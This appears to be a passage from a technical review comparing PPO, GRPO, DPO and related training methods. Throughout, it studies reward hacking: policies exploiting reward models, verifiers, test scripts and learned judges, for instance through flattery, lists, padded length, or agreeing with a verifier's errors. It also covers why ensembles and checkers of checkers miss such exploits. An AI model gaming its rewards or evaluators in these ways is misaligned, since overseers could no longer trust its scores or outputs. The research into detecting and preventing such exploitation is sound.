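The largest comparison of the two approaches measures how well policies perform, not how they exploit the reward. Wei and colleagues completed more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and the same number of responses per batch. They varied the batch size and how much PPO relied on the critic, setting α to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a lower α means more bootstrapping.

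The control tasks were Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and five seeds per setting. For mathematics, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems with three seeds. For longer tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, with one seed. The language models' average scores on test benchmarks were as follows:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
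|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO performs better than GRPO when responses are scarce. At large batch sizes, GRPO outperforms the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and matches the other versions. In the control tasks, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch size, but it needed far more data as episodes grew longer. In Pendulum, it began to outperform the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 for episodes of 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions.

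The critic also saved computing time when batches were small. On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 in an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. With a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18 to 29 per cent less computing time.

In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. Nearly all of the critic's benefit there came from its use as a baseline, which can't bias the expected update.

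These scores can't show which exploits a policy learned, since a policy that games a few tests and one that doesn't could have the same average. The terminal runs allow a crude check. If GRPO had learned tricks specific to the training tasks' test scripts, its score on held-out tasks from the same collection should have risen more than its score on other benchmarks. At the largest batch size, GRPO gained 35.8 points on the held-out tasks and 20.9 on the other benchmarks, while PPO with α = 0.5 gained 34.7 and 21.1. The two methods' gains are nearly identical, but this check can't detect a trick that works on all the tests.

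Older control problems favour the critic more clearly. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. PPO did substantially better on every task except CartPole, the pole-balancing task, where it often reached the maximum score and then got worse. The critic-free methods all performed about the same, and GRPO did better with small groups than with large ones.

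Part of PPO's lead may come from the set-up. PPO updated its policy after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the critic-free methods waited for whole episodes. An episode in HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO made almost eight times as many updates there from the same experience. PPO also discounted later rewards (γ = 0.99), and the others did not. No critic-free method learned HalfCheetah without discounting, though GRPO did best there with γ = 0.9. The groups also mixed episodes with different starting positions, whereas the responses in a language model's group share a prompt. The reward in these tasks is the objective itself, so there is no proxy to exploit.

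Sometimes a critic is the only practical choice. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a terminal agent of 122 billion parameters on tasks with more than 300 turns. One batch of attempts took hundreds of hours of simulated computer time, so they made only one attempt per task and used a critic because they had no group of attempts to compare. Their reward counted the tests that an attempt passed, which they note a policy could exploit. They removed tasks with weak tests and watched for responses getting longer, and the agent's score on a separate benchmark rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. An exploitable reward doesn't always lead to damaging hacking, but without a critic-free run for comparison, the critic's effect on this result is unknown.

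### When a tiny difference becomes a full-sized update

Critic-free methods have their own distortions, some of which can create or strengthen an exploit. The best-known distortion comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that this division gives larger advantages to prompts with consistent rewards than to prompts with varied rewards.

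Suppose a reward model scores four responses at 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, and the first differs only in ending with a compliment. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation 0.00433, so the advantages are

(0.71 − 0.7025) / 0.00433 = 1.73

(0.70 − 0.7025) / 0.00433 = −0.58

In another group, one response solves the problem and scores 1, and three fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the compliment as strongly as the solution. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives the compliment an advantage of 0.0075 and the solution an advantage of 0.75.

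PPO implementations commonly normalise too, but over the whole batch, as Fu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both did. This keeps the ratio between the compliment and the solution at about one to a hundred. Normalising by group can therefore change which exploits a policy learns. It favours small, consistent differences in reward that only matter when the responses are otherwise equally good. The policies in *ScalePRM* that split their solutions into ever more steps exploited such a difference.

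The danger of dividing by a group's standard deviation depends on the type of reward. Wei and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 or 1 and at most 16 responses, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of about two at most. Continuous scores have no such minimum. In Pendulum with episodes of 25 actions, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations was 22 times the 5th early in training and 657 times later on, and the version of GRPO with the division fell behind the version without it. Designers who train on a reward model or PRM have much more reason to leave the division out than those who use an answer checker.

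### Length, shared credit and shared errors

The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, a step that Dr. GRPO removes. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.01 per token and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.001. The expected update is the same as if the reward were the advantage divided by length, so longer wrong answers and shorter right ones are rewarded more. A policy that often fails can therefore learn to write longer responses even with a perfect verifier and no critic.

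Giving every token in a response the same advantage adds noise but no bias, since over enough samples a phrase that has no effect on the reward appears as often in good responses as in bad ones. In a small group, though, such a phrase can appear mainly in the successful responses by chance, and training then reinforces it. A critic can make this less likely, but an accurate critic can also speed up the learning of a real exploit by crediting the token that sets it up. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

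Verifier errors tend to affect several responses to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so drawing more responses to the same prompt does little to average the errors out.

Errors that affect every response in a group harm GRPO the least. If a checker rejects all eight correct answers because of their notation, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the only harm is a wasted prompt. Rejecting just one of the eight does more damage, because that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 while the other seven get 0.38. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10 per cent, 57 per cent of all-correct groups contain at least one. This may be why Plesner and colleagues found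 that flipping the rewards of individual responses hurt more than flipping those of whole groups.

The same error would do less damage with a critic. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.9 and the verifier wrongly returns 0, the advantage at λ = 1 is −0.9 before any normalisation over the batch. The critic keeps a single error on an easy prompt from having an unusually large effect, though it doesn't correct the verifier. RLOO and Dr. GRPO also limit the effect, with advantages of −1 and −0.875.

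### Training on preference pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further than GRPO and has neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs by maximising the average of

log σ( τ log [ π(y⁺) π_ref(y⁻) / ( π(y⁻) π_ref(y⁺) ) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, π_ref the starting policy and τ a constant that controls how far the policy may move. This is the usual loss for a reward model, with τ log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. The policy is in effect its own reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that, mathematically, DPO has the same optimal policy as training a reward model and then maximising its score with a KL penalty. Any bias in the preference labels should therefore carry over.

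Because it uses fixed pairs, the loss can also fall when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the starting policy gives both responses in a pair a probability of 0.10, and training lowers y⁺ to 0.05 and y⁻ to 0.01. With τ = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The lost probability of 0.14 has gone to other responses, which may not appear in the data. In online reinforcement learning, the reward model would at least score those responses once the policy generated them.

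In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They found consistent trends in over-optimisation across the KL budgets they tried. These methods have no critic, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the rise and fall of quality doesn't depend on one. It doesn't show that critics make no difference, since DPO also differs from PPO in learning from fixed data.

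In Fu and colleagues' later comparison, DPO ended with a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B, against 0.52 for GRPO on raw scores, although the reward model scored DPO's responses lower. DPO also had the best final win rate on Gemma2-9B. On Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO did better, at 0.84 against 0.77. DPO never samples responses during training, so it can't find an exploit and then repeatedly reinforce it, which may explain its advantage where GRPO hacked the reward. However, the DPO runs covered only between a tenth and a fifth of the data, and over-optimisation might have appeared with longer training.

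### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train the same policy, with the same reward, prompts, optimiser and policy loss, and change only the advantages. Five estimators would separate the possible causes:

| Estimator | Critic bias | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | None | The reference case |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | None | Normalisation, against RLOO |
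| PPO, λ = 1 | None | A learned baseline, against RLOO |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | Yes | Bootstrapping, against PPO with λ = 1 |
| λ = 0.95 with Monte Carlo values instead of a critic | None | Critic error, against PPO with λ = 0.95 |

The last method, Monte Carlo values with λ = 0.95, takes a lot of compute but is necessary. PPO with λ = 0.95 is both more biased and less noisy than PPO with λ = 1, so either could explain a difference between their results. Using Monte Carlo values with λ = 0.95 removes the bias while keeping most of the noise reduction.

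Each estimator would need to be tested with two rewards. The first would be an exact verifier, so any bad behaviour the policy learns must come from the estimator. The second would contain several planted exploits that carry the same reward but work differently: a move early in the response, a phrase at the end, and extra length. It would also include a very small bonus for a harmless feature, to test the effect of normalisation. An exact checker would score every response without influencing training, and a classifier would record which exploit each response used.

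Researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each method, using only the training reward. They should compare methods at equal R̂ and at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, because otherwise a method that learns faster will look more prone to hacking. They should also test several batch sizes, since Wei and colleagues found that which method is better depends on batch size.

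The number of runs matters more than the size of the model, because whether a run discovers an exploit is partly luck. In the experiment with a judging model, for example, five of ten runs collapsed. If one method hacks the reward in half of its runs and another in nine tenths, about 20 runs of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing five estimators on two rewards, with 20 seeds for each combination, would take 200 runs at a single batch size. That is about twice as many language-model runs as Wei and colleagues did, but a model of half a billion parameters would be large enough.

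If the theory is right, the planted exploits will appear under all five estimators once R̂ is high enough, and the small bonus will matter mainly under GRPO. Under the exact verifier, the policy should collapse into short answers only with the bootstrapped critic. If RLOO and PPO with λ = 1 settle on different exploits at the same R̂, then noise alone can determine what a policy learns, and analyzing the expected update will not be enough to predict it.

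## Does a second learned checker correct the first one?

A second learned checker helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the first. Training rewards responses that both checkers overrate, so the protection weakens as the policy learns to produce them. Retraining a checker on the policy's latest responses can restore some of that protection, but only if the new labels come from a source the policy can't exploit.

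### When the errors overlap

Suppose two checkers each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers, and training gives a reward only when both accept. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of wrong answers earn the reward. If they accept exactly the same wrong answers, 10 per cent do, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, for an error rate q and a correlation ρ between the errors,

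P(both accept) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. At that correlation, if two checkers each pass 10 per cent of wrong answers, 2.9 per cent would pass both, compared with 1 per cent if the checkers' errors were independent. They calculate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for this is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Its value never exceeds 1/ρ, so any number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

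The second checker also rejects more correct answers. If each checker independently rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, and an answer must pass both, the pair rejects 19 per cent of correct answers and accepts 1 per cent of wrong ones. J, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with one checker and 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.8 with two, so the pair is better only against systematic errors.

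### Why training finds the shared errors

The 1 per cent figure describes the policy before training. Suppose that this policy gets 2 per cent of its answers right, that both checkers accept every correct answer, and that training makes each accepted answer 100 times as likely relative to each rejected one. The policy then writes the following mix, in rounded figures:

| Checkers | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
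|---|---|---|---|
| One, or two with identical errors | 16% | 77% | 7% |
| Two with independent errors | 51% | 25% | 25% |

The independent checker triples the policy's accuracy. But half of the remaining wrong answers now pass both checkers, up from 1 per cent, although neither checker has changed. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the accepted errors are a fixed set of responses that the policy learns to sample more often. Wrong answers that pass only one checker get no reward and become rarer. Agreement between the checkers is therefore weaker evidence after training than before it.

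Errors can also be shared across prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that hacking increases with the number of prompts on which the same false positive works, and that the effect disappears when each prompt has its own copy of the model. A false positive that both checkers share across many prompts is presumably the most dangerous kind of error, since each of those prompts reinforces the hack.

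### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tested this idea at scale with ensembles of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they disagreed much more about the responses of a policy trained on one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

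Ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining seeds. With the largest models, the summary such an ensemble picked from several candidates beat the initial policy's summary 90 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for a single model. In reinforcement learning, ensembles made over-optimisation less common but did not eliminate it.

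Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits directly. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's responses contained lists, compared with 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all make the same errors on text far from the training data, which is the kind of text the policy ends up producing.

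The main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. A separate language model not trained on those data detected more hacking, so an evaluator can miss an exploit for the same reason the ensemble does.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), these include reward models that share everything except their final layer, and others that differ in small trainable additions throughout the network. One comparison found that ensembles with these additions were more resistant to hacking. Both types start from a single pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious limitation.

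Using unrelated models as judges doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even across providers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different and cheaper kind of judge, and combining the two helped little. Some of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous instructions or disputed human labels, but developers still can't assume that better judges will make more varied errors.

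### A checker for the checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used several layers of checking to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with the reward

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the predicted score and s the mathematician's. This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that invents a fault in a flawed proof still gets full marks if its score is right.

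To close it, experts also rated the verifier's lists of faults, and a second model, the meta-verifier, was trained to predict their ratings. Its rating reflects whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Shao and colleagues then trained the verifier further, with its reward multiplied by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so new expert ratings would be needed to show how much of the rise came from better lists of faults.

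Meta-verification also addresses only one kind of error. It can dismiss a fault that doesn't exist, but it has nothing to review when the verifier misses a real one, and a policy can exploit the faults the verifier misses. Shao and colleagues deal with missed faults by running the verifier many times. A fault that one run catches only 5 per cent of the time escapes all of 64 runs about 4 per cent of the time, but repeated runs don't help with a fault that the verifier can never detect.

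Such a fault can then enter the training data. To label a new proof, the system collects many analyses, and the meta-verifier votes on those that report faults. If it upholds enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no reported fault, the proof gets a 1. Uncertain cases go to experts or are dropped. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the labels could still be consistently wrong about a rare kind of proof, and the next verifier would learn the same error.

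The proof-writing policy also has to assess its own work. Its reward, if the format is right, is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the policy's own score and m the meta-verification rating of its self-assessment. A policy that writes a worthless proof gets up to 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for calling the proof perfect. This encourages honesty as long as the verifier is right. If the verifier wrongly gives the proof a 1, the policy can earn 1 by agreeing but at most 0.76 by scoring it 0. The policy therefore learns to agree with the verifier, mistakes included.

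The models are also closely related, so they are likely to share blind spots. One model learned both verification and meta-verification, the policy started from that model's weights, and the next verifier started from a model that combined that model's skills with the policy's.

The best evidence that they did little damage comes from human experts, who graded the final proofs for 24 contest problems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A long search had selected these proofs for high verifier scores, and that selection would have favoured exploits if they were common. On problems it failed to solve fully, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report how often a wrong proof passed all 64 checks, or compare exploitation with and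 without the meta-verifier.

### Retraining the checker as the policy changes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update a PRM throughout training. Their method, PRIME, gives token yₜ the reward

r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ]

where π_φ is the PRM, itself a language model, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. In each round, the policy writes responses and a verifier checks the final answers. The PRM then learns to make the sum of its token rewards predict whether the answer was correct, so it needs no step labels. The policy trains on the verifier's reward and the token rewards together.

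PRIME raised performance by 6.9 per cent over the verifier's reward alone and learned about 2.5 times as fast. Judged against verified answers, a PRM trained in advance and then frozen was accurate at first but became steadily worse at telling the policy's correct responses from its wrong ones, while the updated PRM improved. Exploitation would cause the frozen PRM's decline, but it could also have lost accuracy because the responses had become unfamiliar.

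A frozen PRM is risky here because the token rewards in the formula are differences in potential and the last potential is not set to zero. The policy can therefore gain by raising the PRM's score for the finished response without improving the answer. Updating the PRM can't correct the verifier, because the PRM learns from the verifier's verdicts. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, the PRM learns to reward that reasoning.

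*RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier by reinforcement learning instead. The verifier writes whether each step is correct and then gives a final verdict. Its reward depends on whether the verdict matches the known answer, plus a bonus for format. It is updated once for every three policy updates. Early in training, when most solutions were wrong, the verifier learned to label every solution incorrect, so the designers had to give more weight to the rarer class. Known answers also supply most of the policy's reward, and the weight of the step judgements shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 under GRPO to limit reward hacking.

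With this verifier, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1 per cent, against 37.0 for GRPO alone. On a simple task with exact step labels, joining the last letters of words, the verifier's step judgements improved even though it was trained only on outcomes. A policy trained with a frozen verifier did worse than one trained with no verifier, but the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so this result is not evidence against using an accurate one. These tests measured accuracy and did not check whether the policy exploited the step judgements.

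RL Tango subtracts the group's average step reward once for every step, much like the baseline that led Cheng and colleagues' policies to stop writing blank lines. This could encourage similar behaviour, though the small weight on step judgements probably limits the effect.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect retraining to help. They study simulators, which policies exploit much as they exploit reward models, and treat learning as a game:

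min over M̂, max over π, of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

Here M is the real environment and M̂ is the simulator. An adversary picks policies that expose the simulator's errors, and the simulator learns from each one. If it learns fast enough, the average gap between its predictions and the true values shrinks towards zero. But every round needs data from the real environment, which for a reward model means reliable labels for the policy's newest responses. PRIME and RL Tango have such labels for final answers but not for steps, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used none in its last two rounds.

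### A policy that judges itself

Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses such labels to support its judgement on tasks that have none. For creative writing and open questions, the model compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward. Training also keeps updating the model's judging with its responses to problems with checkable answers, in the hope that what it learns from mathematics and programming will improve its judgement elsewhere.

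This corrects only errors that show up on both kinds of task. A judge that learns to spot a false calculation may still overrate flattery. The policy is likely to write what the judge overrates, because they are the same model. Moonshot added rules against opening with praise or explaining why a response is good, but acknowledges that its criteria may favour confident answers even where caution would be better, partly because they discourage disclaimers. Kimi K2's benchmark scores and win rates measure the whole model, so they can't show whether the policy exploited the judge.

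### Testing with a checker the policy never saw

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a trained policy with both its training verifier and a panel of verifiers that were not used to train it. A policy that has really improved should score well with both.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Policies trained on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, which agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, or a strong one, which agreed 92 per cent of the time. On medical questions, the weak verifier's rate of giving credit that the panel would have refused began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points, with similar increases for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200, while the one trained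 with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. If the panel shares some of the verifier's errors, the true rate of undeserved credit is higher. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided that uncertainty because their task had an exact checker.

Newer systems differ in whether the checker changes during use. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) rewrites an agent's grading criteria as the agent changes. A language model reads reports of successful and failed runs and proposes criteria that separate them, giving priority to failures that no existing criterion caught. *Reward Engine* (2026) instead tests its reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles earlier cases, and then freezes the reward. Unlike a frozen reward, rewritten criteria can adapt to an exploit that appears later, but only if something other than the current criteria has already marked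 the exploited runs as failures.
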